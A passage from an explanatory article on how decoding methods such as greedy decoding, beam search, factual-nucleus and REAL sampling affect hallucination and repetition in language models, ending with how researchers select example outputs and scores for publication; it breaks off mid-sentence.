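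According to the human annotators, delayed beam search produced the most distinct supported sentences of the five methods, 23.3% against 20.1% for ordinary beam search. But by the same rough estimate as before, it also produced about 23 distinct false sentences per 100, twice as many as ordinary beam search. Drawing more tokens at random before switching to beam search reduced the number of supported sentences towards that of top-k sampling.

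Blocking repeated sequences was less successful. The automatic checker gave beam search with 20-token blocking the highest score for distinct supported sentences, 15.3%, but human annotators gave it 19.7%, slightly below ordinary beam search. Massarelli and colleagues found that the model often avoided an exact repeat by changing a word or two without changing the meaning, so the checker could count a reworded sentence as new.

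Lee and colleagues' factual-nucleus sampling reduces the randomness gradually. They reasoned that almost any opening can lead to a true sentence, while few words are right by the time a sentence reaches its factual detail. Their method therefore lowers the nucleus threshold with each token and resets it at the start of the next sentence:

p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, p the starting threshold, λ the rate of decay and ω the lowest value allowed. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth. It stays at 0.3 from the twelfth token on.

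The 1.3-billion-parameter model gave these results on true prompts. Diversity here is the share of distinct four-word sequences across ten outputs for the same prompt. Greedy decoding produces the same text all ten times, so its diversity score is necessarily very low.

| Method | Named-entity error | Repetition | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
| Decay only (λ = 0.9) | 41.1% | 30.7% | 0.43 |
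| Decay and reset | 41.5% | 10.3% | 0.52 |
| Decay, reset and lower limit (ω = 0.3) | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |

The full method keeps most of greedy decoding's advantage and cuts repetition by nearly four-fifths. Resetting the threshold at each new sentence accounts for most of that reduction. Lee and colleagues also found that, at the same level of diversity, their method had a lower error than nucleus sampling with fixed thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9.

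The method depends on facts coming late in a sentence, but "In 1887 the bridge opened" puts the date near the front, where the threshold is still high. A randomly sampled opening can also leave the model with a claim it can't complete correctly, as "built" rather than "designed" did in the bridge example.

Changing the training had a larger effect than any of these decoding methods. Lee and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia, adding the article's title to each sentence and computing the loss only on the second half of each sentence. With factual-nucleus sampling, its named-entity error fell from 42.1% to 23.6%, not far above the 530-billion-parameter model's error with greedy decoding. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text barely changed the error.

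### REAL sampling

A high threshold is harmless when many continuations would be acceptable but risky when only one would be true. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposed telling these cases apart by estimating how uncertain a much larger model would be.

They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out:

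H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

At the start of a sentence, models of every size have high entropy because there are many reasonable ways to begin. After "The screenwriter of the film is", entropy tends to fall as models get larger, since larger models are more likely to have stored the name. Chang and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter network on the entropies of Pythia models of different sizes. For any text so far, it predicts the curve of entropy against model size, including the level that the curve would approach for an infinitely large model. The gap between the two sets the nucleus threshold:

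threshold = exp(−(H_model − H_∞) / T)

H_model is the predicted entropy of the model generating the text, and H_∞ is the predicted entropy of the infinitely large model. T is a parameter of the method and is separate from the sampling temperature.

In the earlier example, a model gives one year a probability of 0.10 and 18 others 0.05 each, so its entropy is about 2.93. If an infinitely large model would be certain of the year, H_∞ is zero, and with T = 1 the threshold is about 0.05. Only the most probable year remains, as in greedy decoding. At the start of a sentence, where the two entropies might be nearly equal, the threshold would be close to 1 and almost any token could follow.

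Chang and colleagues prove that with T = 1 the method excludes every false candidate, provided that the entropy gap is exact and that the model's top candidates are correct and have the right relative probabilities. The second condition fails in the cases that matter most for small models. If the model hasn't stored the year, the method still leaves the model's most probable guess, which in this example is right 10% of the time.

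The main tests of REAL sampling used Pythia-6.9B and Lee and colleagues' prompts. REAL sampling was more accurate than nucleus sampling at the same level of diversity. Contrastive decoding favours tokens that are much more probable under a large model than under a small one. REAL sampling combined with contrastive decoding was more accurate than greedy decoding and more diverse than nucleus sampling at p = 0.5. The extra network that REAL sampling uses slowed generation by about 11%.

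A human evaluation on 100 prompts gave more modest results. Judges compared pairs of texts for factual accuracy:

| Comparison | First better | Tie | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL against top-p (p = 0.6) | 26% | 53.5% | 20.5% |
| Contrastive decoding against top-p | 31% | 49.5% | 19.5% |
| REAL against contrastive decoding | 22.5% | 46.5% | 31% |
| REAL with contrastive decoding against top-p | 35.5% | 43% | 21.5% |

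Only the last difference is statistically significant. The evaluation also used REAL sampling on its own at T = 2, where the proof no longer guarantees that the method excludes false candidates.

### Instruction-tuned models

The decoding method affects accuracy less in instruction-tuned models. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, tested 14 methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, a tuned model with 7 billion parameters. They measured factual accuracy with FActScore, the percentage of a text's individual claims that are correct.

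Beam search scored highest, at 47.8%. Greedy decoding, the simplest and most common deterministic method, scored 44.7%, about the same as temperature sampling (45.1%) and nucleus sampling (44.8%) and about 2 points below two less common sampling methods. Because the top three methods were all deterministic, Shi and colleagues conclude that deterministic methods tend to hallucinate less, but this doesn't hold for greedy decoding. The lowest score, 36.4%, also came from a deterministic method, DoLa, which failed to end its answers properly.

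Shi and colleagues reported each method at its best setting for each test, which gave the random methods an advantage. For temperature sampling, the best setting was often a temperature of 0.1 or 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding.

Shi and colleagues also measured how concentrated the two models' predictions were on news text, where average entropy was 2.37 for the base model and 0.52 for the tuned model. When one token has nearly all the probability, greedy decoding and sampling usually choose the same one, so the decoding method made less difference to the tuned model's accuracy on commonsense questions. The tuned model got 50.6% right with greedy decoding and 53.2% with nucleus sampling, while the base model got 62.9% and 56.5%. They didn't run the factual test on the base model.

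Scores also varied less between decoding methods in larger models. On a set of maths problems, the standard deviation across the 14 methods was 23% of the average score for the 7-billion-parameter base model and 12% for the 70-billion-parameter one. If this trend continues below 7 billion parameters, the choice of decoding method should matter most for the smallest base models.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, found that the best decoding method depended on the subject. They put questions from five fields to Llama 2 7B Chat and had GPT-4 extract the factual statements from each answer and judge them. The table shows the average percentage of false statements per answer, not counting statements GPT-4 marked as "unknown" as false. The last row is the plain average of the five fields.

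| Field | Greedy | Top-p, p = 0.5 | Top-k, k = 20 | Beam, width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 26.7 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 32.5 |
| Finance | 24.6 | 21.3 | 19.8 | 21.1 |
| Science | 14.1 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 14.6 |
| Education | 27.7 | 25.5 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Open domain | 33.2 | 30.7 | 31.0 | 29.2 |
| Average | 25.2 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 24.5 |

Greedy decoding was the best of the four methods in biomedicine and science and the worst in the other three fields. Li and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding suits specialist subjects and sampling suits open-ended ones, but they don't establish why. The four methods' averages across the fields differ by no more than about 1 point. For ChatGPT, which they could test only with greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, the averages are 13.8% and 13.9%.

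These results are the best evidence for Lamba and colleagues' view, since greedy decoding produced more false statements in three fields. But Li and colleagues kept only questions to which ChatGPT gave noticeably different answers on three attempts, so the comparison leaves out facts that models recall reliably.

### Temperature tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of temperature show the same contrast between tuned and base models. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) tested three models on 240 arithmetic problems, using greedy decoding and sampling from the full vocabulary at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

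| Model | Greedy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B, base | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tuned | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, tuned | 30.4 | 30.1 | 30.4 | 30.3 |

Only the base model got worse as the temperature rose. Grover attributes the difference to instruction tuning, but only one base model was tested, so its other features could also explain the result. The drop was also small in absolute terms, from about 14 correct answers out of 240 to about 9.

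In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) asked four 7-billion-parameter models medical and health questions at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. They turned each answer and a reference answer into sets of linked facts and scored the similarity of the two sets from 0 to 1. For tuned versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, the scores mostly changed by no more than 0.02. The score for Falcon-7B, included as a baseline, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one set of questions and from 0.45 to 0.39 on the other.

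Neither test measures recall of facts from training. Arithmetic has rules that a model can learn, and Arumugam and colleagues supplied a source text with each question. Their results show that tuned models can stay accurate under random sampling when the answer is in the supplied text, but recall of a barely stored fact, such as a birth date, may be more prone to error. A 2025 study by Kulkarni and colleagues did examine hallucination, and it also found less under greedy and beam decoding.

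### Which claims hold up

For small base models, the evidence suggests that greedy decoding states fewer falsehoods than nucleus sampling at ordinary settings such as p = 0.9. The most direct measurements date from 2022 and used models trained on far less text than current ones, so the size of the gap may have changed. The direction of the gap is more certain, because Lee and colleagues found it at every model size from 126 million to 530 billion parameters and the calculation for a single detail predicts it. Greedy decoding has no clear advantage over sampling that is nearly greedy.

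Beam search did better than greedy decoding in the 2019 human evaluation and on Llama 2 7B Chat. Some of its lead on base models probably comes from repeating the prompt. Repetition may be acceptable to someone who wants a low proportion of false sentences, but it is of little use to someone who wants more information about a subject.

Greedy decoding, beam search and low temperatures don't generally cause more hallucinations, but they can make them harder to detect. When a model's most probable answer is wrong, these methods keep giving that answer, so running the model again won't reveal that it was unsure. With random sampling, the reader may see a date change from one run to the next and know to check it.

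For instruction-tuned models, changing the decoding method usually changes the rate of false statements by a few percentage points, and not always in the same direction. The method matters more for base models, but changing it still leaves most of the false statements. With greedy decoding, nearly half the names that the 126-million-parameter model wrote were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article.

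## Repetition, and how one false statement leads to more

Greedy decoding and beam search often produce repetitive text, which leaves fewer separate statements that could be false. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues measured how often this happens in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They gave GPT-2 Large, which has about 770 million parameters, the openings of web pages and let it write up to 200 tokens, for 5,000 texts in all. A text counted as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times. The last column gives the geometric mean probability per token, calculated from their published scores.

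| Text | Ends in repetition | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 0.08 |
| Greedy | 73.66% | 0.67 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 0.68 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 0.29 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 0.10 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 0.08 |

People's writing is much less predictable than greedy output. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious, so a model trained to predict one word at a time won't solve the problem just by getting bigger.

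Wider beams repeat less, largely because they produce shorter texts. At widths of 64 and above, the model tended to stop right after the opening.

One example in "The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" begins with a sentence about whales stranded on the coast of Western Australia. In the two sentences that beam search generated next, the claim that strandings rose by more than 50 per cent in the past year appears four times, although the figure isn't in the opening.

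### How a loop forms

Each repetition makes the next one more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect on a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens, pasted each one into the model's context up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of each of its tokens at every repetition.

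When a sentence appeared for the second time, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further repetition until they levelled off. Even the random strings showed this effect, so repetition can make a sentence more probable even if it is implausible or false.

Xu and colleagues think the model has learned a shortcut, which is to copy the word that followed the same phrase earlier in the text. If "oranges" followed "I love" before, it is likely to do so again. Copying is useful for names, which recur throughout an article. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites evidence that some neurons specialise in repetition and become more active each time the text repeats.

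Sentences that were initially more probable reached high probabilities after fewer repetitions. This is a problem for greedy decoding, because it favours probable sentences. In one example, the model continued a passage about an unnamed lunar crater with "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", then repeated that sentence until the printed example ends.

A made-up example shows why random sampling can escape a loop. Suppose a ten-token sentence has started to repeat, and at each step the model gives a probability of 0.95 to the token that continues the repetition and 0.05 to one alternative. Greedy decoding picks the more likely token every time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, chance of copying the whole sentence once more, and a 0.006 chance of copying it ten more times. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the token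 that continues the repetition rises to 0.997, and the chance of ten more copies rises to 0.76.

The actual chance of leaving the loop is lower than this, because the probability of the repeated text keeps rising as the loop continues. Greedy decoding follows only one text, so it has no alternative to switch to. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes loops that continue until the program reaches its token limit.

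Looping also makes probability a poor guide to whether a sentence is true. An invented sentence can start with a low probability and have a very high one by its fifth appearance, although the model has gained no information about the subject.

### Weaker models repeat and stronger ones invent

Ivgi and colleagues argue that repetition and hallucination are both responses to a lack of stored facts. To create that lack, they wrote 95 list questions that ask for 25 answers when far fewer exist, such as one asking for 25 colours in the Olympic rings. They tested eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, as well as models from the OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and mostly used greedy decoding. They counted an answer as correct or hallucinated only the first time it appeared, and as a repetition after that.

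Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers, but they also gave more invented ones and repeated themselves less. Longer training had a similar effect. After its first 2 to 4 billion tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter model mostly repeated answers, and with more training it gave more correct answers and more invented ones.

Ivgi and colleagues also made 100 questions with no correct answer by taking questions, such as one about the manga drawn by a particular artist, and replacing their subjects with people who don't exist. Hallucinations made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones. None of the Pythia models declined to answer.

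Asking for 25 answers pushes a model to invent some, so the original 95 questions were also tested without the number. The pattern remained. From the smaller Pythia models to the larger ones, repeated answers fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list, while invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

They also tried showing base models three example lists that stopped once the correct answers ran out. Pythia and OLMo models changed little, but Llama models more often moved on to a new topic. When they told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all hallucinated more.

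The same order appears within a single output, where a model usually gives correct answers first, then inventions, then repetitions. In the list of planets described earlier, the eight planets and five wrong answers were followed by twelve entries that repeated Ceres, Pallas, Vesta or Juno, so every repetition was also a wrong answer. Ivgi and colleagues compared the order of answers with random orderings and found a clear difference for every model and set of questions they tested (p < 10⁻⁸).

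Biographies become repetitive more gradually. The model first rewords what it has already written and only later copies it exactly. In Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens, the number of different tokens is typically 70% to 80% of the total. For the weaker models' biographies, this figure dropped below 50% after about 150 tokens.

Raising either the temperature or the nucleus sampling threshold replaced repeated text with made-up text. Pythia-12B also gave fewer correct answers at higher temperatures, probably because random sampling sometimes skipped correct answers that greedy decoding would have chosen.

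### Why a larger model can invent more and still be more accurate

These results seem to conflict with studies in which larger models make fewer errors. Much of the conflict disappears once it is clear what each study divides by. Ivgi and colleagues count inventions as a share of all the answers, including repetitions. Most other studies count false claims as a share of the claims a model makes. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as these invented results for a list of 25 show:

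| Model | Correct | Invented | Repeated | Invented, share of all 25 | Invented, share of different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2 | 4 | 19 | 16% | 67% |
| Larger | 8 | 8 | 9 | 32% | 50% |

The larger model invents twice as many answers, but any particular answer it gives is more likely to be right.

Every distinct answer about a subject that doesn't exist is false, whatever the size of the model. The rise from 15% to over 30% therefore shows that larger models repeat themselves less. It doesn't show whether their claims about real subjects are less reliable.

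In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), Qwen3 models wrote biographies, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. The share of supported claims was 8.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 47.5% for the 8-billion one and 67.2% for the 14-billion one. The share also rose with size among Llama models, from 30.9% at 1 billion parameters to 53.6% at 3 billion.

Very obscure people may be a real exception. Ivgi and colleagues report that larger Pythia models wrote more claims about them and hallucinated at a higher rate. However, their checker used only the person's own Wikipedia article and sometimes made mistakes. In a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky, it marked the true statement "The OA is a Netflix series" as a hallucination, although the biography did wrongly give her a role in the series. The checker also counted that role as two separate hallucinations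 because the model worded it differently the second time.

### How one false detail leads to others

A false detail can lead to more errors even if the model never repeats it, because it becomes part of the context for everything that follows. In the earlier bridge example, suppose the model names Thomas Telford as the designer of a bridge that opened in 1887. Telford died in 1834, so if the model has learned when he worked, it will give more probability to an opening date that is decades too early. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the general mechanism, in which false statements in the context strengthen the model's association with further false ones.

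In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether an earlier false statement leads models to make errors they would otherwise avoid. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, using greedy decoding. The sets asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities.

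The models usually answered "Yes" or "No" in the first token, before working through the problem, and then gave reasons for that answer. GPT-4, for example, wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factorisation, but that product is 9685. When Zhang and colleagues asked about such claims in a separate conversation, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Sampling at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 made little difference. Beam search might have helped by keeping a candidate text that began with the other answer, but OpenAI's interface didn't offer it.

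This is good evidence that committing to an answer early can cause errors that aren't due to missing knowledge, though the percentages may be too high. Because the numbers were prime, the right reply to "Is it divisible by 13?" was always "No", so a model that tends to answer "No" would appear to recognise its mistakes. The questions also needed calculation or search, while a small model writing a biography mostly has to recall facts.

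The effect looks much weaker for biographies. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people with greedy decoding. They then changed facts in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue from there. The table shows the percentage of facts that were correct.

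| First sentence | In the first sentence | In the second | In all later sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 92.0 | 90.8 |
| Altered | 83.0 | 91.5 | 91.2 |

The altered sentence did almost no damage to the rest. But a birth date is a mild test, since little in an actor's career depends on it. A wrong profession or nationality could affect many more sentences.

Accuracy still fell as the biographies got longer, from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it can reliably reproduce. In 400-word texts about only a person's early life or only their career, 86.0% of the facts were correct, compared with 88.3% in 400-word texts that covered both. This fits Ivgi and colleagues' finding that models give correct answers first and invented ones later.

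GPT-4o is far larger than the models discussed here, and Chakrabarti's results show a stronger link between neighbouring errors in small models. The table covers only texts that the models wrote at a temperature of 1 and that contained both true and false claims.

| Qwen3 model | Next claim false after a true claim | Next claim false after a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% |
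| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% |

Chakrabarti concludes that larger models snowball faster, because the ratio between the two columns rises from 1.08 to 1.71. Larger models are still more accurate in absolute terms, and the 8-billion-parameter model makes fewer errors just after a false claim than the 0.6-billion-parameter model makes after a true one. The smallest model is wrong so often that a previous error makes little difference to its error rate.

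Neighbouring errors may be linked without one causing the next. Claims that sit together often concern the same part of a subject, such as someone's childhood, and the model may lack facts about all of it. For the smallest model, the link was stronger under greedy decoding (1.43 times) than at a temperature of 1 (1.07 times), but that test used only 32 prompts. Loops may also have inflated the greedy figure if the checker counted a repeated false claim as a new one.

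Chakrabarti also tested cause and effect in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. At each step where a model's probabilities differed greatly from a larger model's, a program lowered the probability of tokens for which the difference was far from its average. Doing this only in the words between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. So the text after an error influences whether another follows. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the larger model's probabilities also add information that the smaller model lacks.

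Later errors in a chain are also harder to detect. One common test has a model answer several times and measures its uncertainty by how much the answers differ in meaning. In Qwen3 models, this uncertainty was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run.

### Repetition penalties and blocked sequences

Software usually fights loops by changing the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The most common method, the repetition penalty, comes from work by Keskar and colleagues in 2019. It divides a token's score by a constant θ, often 1.2, if the token has appeared before. If the score is negative, programs multiply by θ instead, so that the token always becomes less likely. A frequency penalty subtracts an amount that grows with the number of appearances:

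- **Repetition penalty:** new score = z / θ for positive z, or z × θ for negative z
- **Frequency penalty:** new score = z − α × number of earlier appearances

Neither penalty distinguishes a pointless repetition from a necessary one. Suppose a model has correctly written that a bridge opened in 1887, and a later sentence needs the year again. The model gives "1887" a score of 6.0 and "1889", which hasn't appeared yet, 5.5. With θ at 1.2, the penalty lowers the score of "1887" to 5.0, so greedy decoding writes the wrong year, "1889".

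Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, found that neither the repetition penalty nor the frequency penalty reliably stopped loops in two models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models write long chains of reasoning, up to 24,000 tokens in the tests. With the repetition penalty, up to about 4% of outputs still looped at low temperatures, and strengthening the penalty stopped the models from using spaces and full stops properly. With the frequency penalty, a model could repeat one token until the penalty grew too large, then start repeating another.

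Their own method penalises a token only when it would extend a match with recent text, and the penalty grows with the length of the match. It almost eliminated loops without lowering scores on maths and science questions. Those scores don't show whether the method leads to more invented facts in ordinary prose.

A stricter approach forbids any sequence of n tokens from appearing twice. If n is 3 and the text already contains "Princess Margaret married", the program sets the probability of "married" to zero the next time "Princess Margaret" appears. Xu and colleagues point out that such rules also block necessary repetition, such as that of names and set phrases. They instead trained their model on artificially repeated sentences, so that it learned to make each further copy less likely.

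*Context Tokens are Anchors* (2026) reports that penalties on repeated sequences often reduced accuracy, probably because they force the model to substitute another token. Its tests used models that answer questions about images and generate text by a different process, so they are only indirect evidence. The human evaluation by Massarelli and colleagues, described earlier, is more relevant to small base models. It also found that blocking repeated sequences made beam search less accurate, although part of that drop may have occurred because the output contained fewer copies of the true opening sentence.

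Even a penalty that blocked only pointless repetition could lead to new inventions. If a model is looping because it has run out of facts, blocking the loop doesn't give it more facts. In the planet example, a program that banned repeated answers would have made the model name twelve more "planets" after Juno. Ivgi and colleagues didn't test repetition penalties, but their temperature experiments are consistent with this, since fewer repetitions came with more inventions.

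Ending the text at the first repetition avoids forcing the model to produce more false statements. It doesn't remove the earlier ones, which in Ivgi and colleagues' lists usually appeared before the repetitions began. A shorter length limit can remove some of those too, but it also removes any correct facts that would have come later.

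## How example outputs are chosen for papers and demonstrations

Anyone who prints a model's output has to decide where to cut it, and that choice affects how many errors readers see. In the planet example, they would see no mistakes in the first eight items but five in the first thirteen.

Where to cut the text is only one of the choices behind a printed example. Suppose a developer wants to show a small base model writing local history. They write openings about five bridges and run each one on two checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), once with greedy decoding and once with each of four beam widths. That gives 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 texts without any random sampling. They print the best one, cut after the third sentence because the fourth repeats the second. A reader with the same model and settings can reproduce the text but doesn't know about the other 49.

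Each choice can change how accurate the model looks. A famous bridge is an easier subject than an obscure one. In the earlier example with Telford, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.2 made beam search state a date instead of a designer. A shorter excerpt is less likely to contain an error. If each sentence independently has an 80% chance of being true, a ten-sentence excerpt has only an 11% chance of being free of errors.

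Short excerpts can also make models look more fluent. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) had nine people compare 35-word openings from twelve models and from real web pages. Two of the models ranked above the human writing. When Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large language model, compared the full texts of up to 1,024 tokens, it rated the human writing far above every model. The shorter length may explain only part of this reversal, because the judges also differed and each source had fewer than 50 human comparisons.

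### How a poor model can supply three good examples

Suppose a model gives a correct answer to one prompt in ten, and its developer tries n different prompts and prints three correct answers. The chance of having at least three to print is:

P(at least 3) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ − n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ − [n(n − 1)/2] × 0.1² × 0.9ⁿ⁻²

For 20 prompts this is 1 − 0.122 − 0.270 − 0.285, or about 0.32. The table compares this model with one that is right nine times in ten.

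| Prompts tried | Right on 10% of prompts | Right on 90% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 73% |
| 10 | 7% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 32% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 89% | over 99.9% |

If the developer tried three prompts, three correct answers are strong evidence, because the better model is 729 times as likely to produce them. If the developer tried 50 prompts, the better model is only 1.13 times as likely to produce at least three correct answers. The printed examples look the same in both cases, so a reader can't interpret them without knowing how many prompts the developer tried.

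The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. The 50 bridge texts aren't, because a model that has not stored the name of a bridge's designer will probably get it wrong at most beam widths. Results from 50 prompts, each about a different bridge, would be closer to the figures in the table.

Showing only failures misleads in the same way. A model that is wrong on one prompt in ten has an 89% chance of giving at least three false answers to 50 prompts, and a critic who prints only those can make the model look much less accurate than it is. Even an example chosen in good faith can mislead. Lee and colleagues' passage about preventing cancer makes greedy decoding look worse than nucleus sampling, the opposite of their overall result.

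### GPT-2's selected and unselected samples

OpenAI published both kinds of example when it released GPT-2. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), presents samples its staff chose by hand. In a footnote, OpenAI calls this "meta-cherry-picking" but says it believes the samples are "not too unrepresentative".

OpenAI also reported in the announcement that getting a good sample took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training text, such as Brexit and *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. OpenAI did not define "reasonable", and a text can be reasonable in style but have the wrong dates.

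The best-known sample continues a made-up news report about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI picked it from ten texts generated with top-k sampling at k = 40. On average, the best of ten random texts ranks above about 91% (10/11) of what the model would write for that prompt, by the standard used to choose it. The chosen text still gives the unicorns four horns. The prompt also made factual errors hard to notice because readers can't look up details of an invented event.

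OpenAI also printed unselected continuations of randomly chosen web pages, with its smallest and largest models side by side. One page was about Muslim rule in Spain. The smallest model dated the Spanish Empire to the 9th century BC and named a "King Alfred II of Sweden". The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote that a "Ferdinand IX" won the Battle of Poitiers in 1189. Neither king existed, and both passages are mostly grammatical. These samples are more informative about false statements than the unicorn sample.

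Much larger collections were also available. A folder of samples that OpenAI described as unfiltered included texts generated at temperatures of 1 and 0.7 and with top-k sampling. In May 2019, OpenAI released two million random samples from GPT-2. For each of the model's four sizes, there were 250,000 generated at a temperature of 1 and 250,000 with top-k sampling at k = 40. Researchers could use these to measure errors under those two settings, but they would have to generate new texts to study greedy decoding or beam search.

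It helps when a paper states how its examples were chosen, but readers also need the result for the whole set. OpenAI listed the largest GPT-2 model's 30 most confident answers to general-knowledge questions, and 22 of them were correct. Across all the questions, the model got 4.1% right.

### Why authors show greedy and beam outputs

Greedy decoding and beam search produce one text per prompt, so an author can't rerun a prompt until a good answer appears. Readers can usually reproduce the text, and comparing two models on one prompt is simpler because neither gets a lucky or unlucky random draw. These are good reasons to use a deterministic method, but the author can still choose among prompts, checkpoints and settings. The printed text may also differ from the outputs the authors scored, as with most of the TinyStories examples.

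The label on an example output can be accurate but incomplete. leogao2 (2019) posted the smallest GPT-2 model's continuation of the unicorn prompt, describing it as an "unmodified sample" with a beam width of 8, a top-k of 2 and a repetition penalty. The continuation attributes the discovery to a study in *Science Advances*, a real journal that published no such study. "Unmodified" means that nobody edited the text, but the description doesn't give the strength of the penalty or the number of settings tried. The top-k setting also suggests that the program made random draws, in which case another run could produce a different text.

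Yoshida labels the beam-search outputs in the main text of his thesis as "selected". They come from models including GPT-2 medium fine-tuned on stories, with a beam width of 5. An appendix contains outputs labeled as randomly selected from the same experiments, so readers can check whether those in the main text are unusually good.

A random sample represents only the set it was drawn from. Yoshida also prints LLaMA-7B's most probable outputs for ten prompts, selected at random from those for which that output was not empty. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of the prompts, so the ten examples represent only the other 29.3%. The caption states the restriction, but a reader who skipped it would get too favourable an impression.

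### Drawing examples at random

Franca and Tong used a stricter procedure in their 2026 paper on generative perplexity, a score based on how predictable a model's text is to a second model. For each model they generated 1,024 texts and made no further changes to the collection. They then drew uniformly at random from it to choose what to print, without reading or filtering the candidates. They left in stray symbols from the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and printed each text with its number in the collection. When they shortened a text, they always printed only its opening.

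The sample drawn for Plaid, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, was number 445, which gives advice about computer viruses. It says that "300 million people are infected per year" and cites a study of 22,000 people from mid-2016, with percentages for how many would click on an attachment. It gives no author or title for the study, and the web address that follows contains the non-word "optigate". Franca and Tong did not check the figures, but nothing in the text supports them.

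Plaid is a diffusion model, which refines many positions in a text at once instead of writing from left to right, so the example is not evidence about greedy decoding or beam search. The display procedure would work for those methods too. An author could fix a set of greedy outputs for 1,000 prompts, then draw a few to print. These would show a typical kind of output, but one text per model is far too little to estimate an error rate.

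A random draw prevents cherry-picking only if the author accepts the first result instead of redrawing until a good example comes up. One safeguard is to fix the seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices, and record the draw before looking at the candidates.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how leading models apply legal rules, began with three showcase tasks that the researchers picked because the tasks' structure suited the system they were testing. To check whether the result depended on that choice, they had a program pick six more from 153 unused tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, and recorded the picks before reading the task descriptions. They also published a seed for two further tasks that they had not yet run.

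Most of the six random tasks required classifying a single clause, whereas the showcase tasks used rules with several conditions. A difference in results could therefore come from the type of task as well as from selection. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to define a set of tasks with several conditions before sampling from it at random.

### Choosing which scores to report

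Authors can also choose which scores to report. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p sampling, which draws only from tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. They reported that it produced better and more varied text than other sampling methods. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence for the method in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*.

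Nguyen and colleagues' human evaluation covered three methods, but their original paper reported results for only two. The missing scores, for plain random sampling, made up a third of the data. They added these scores to a table after the critics raised the issue. Schaeffer and colleagues then compared min-p with the other two methods on quality and diversity at three temperatures, using the settings meant to produce more varied text. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons, but in only 1 after correcting for the number of tests.

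Another test used a language model as the judge. It measured how often the judge preferred each method's output to plain sampling at a temperature of 1. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, there were two scores for each method, and the paper reported the higher one for min-p and the lower one for top-p:

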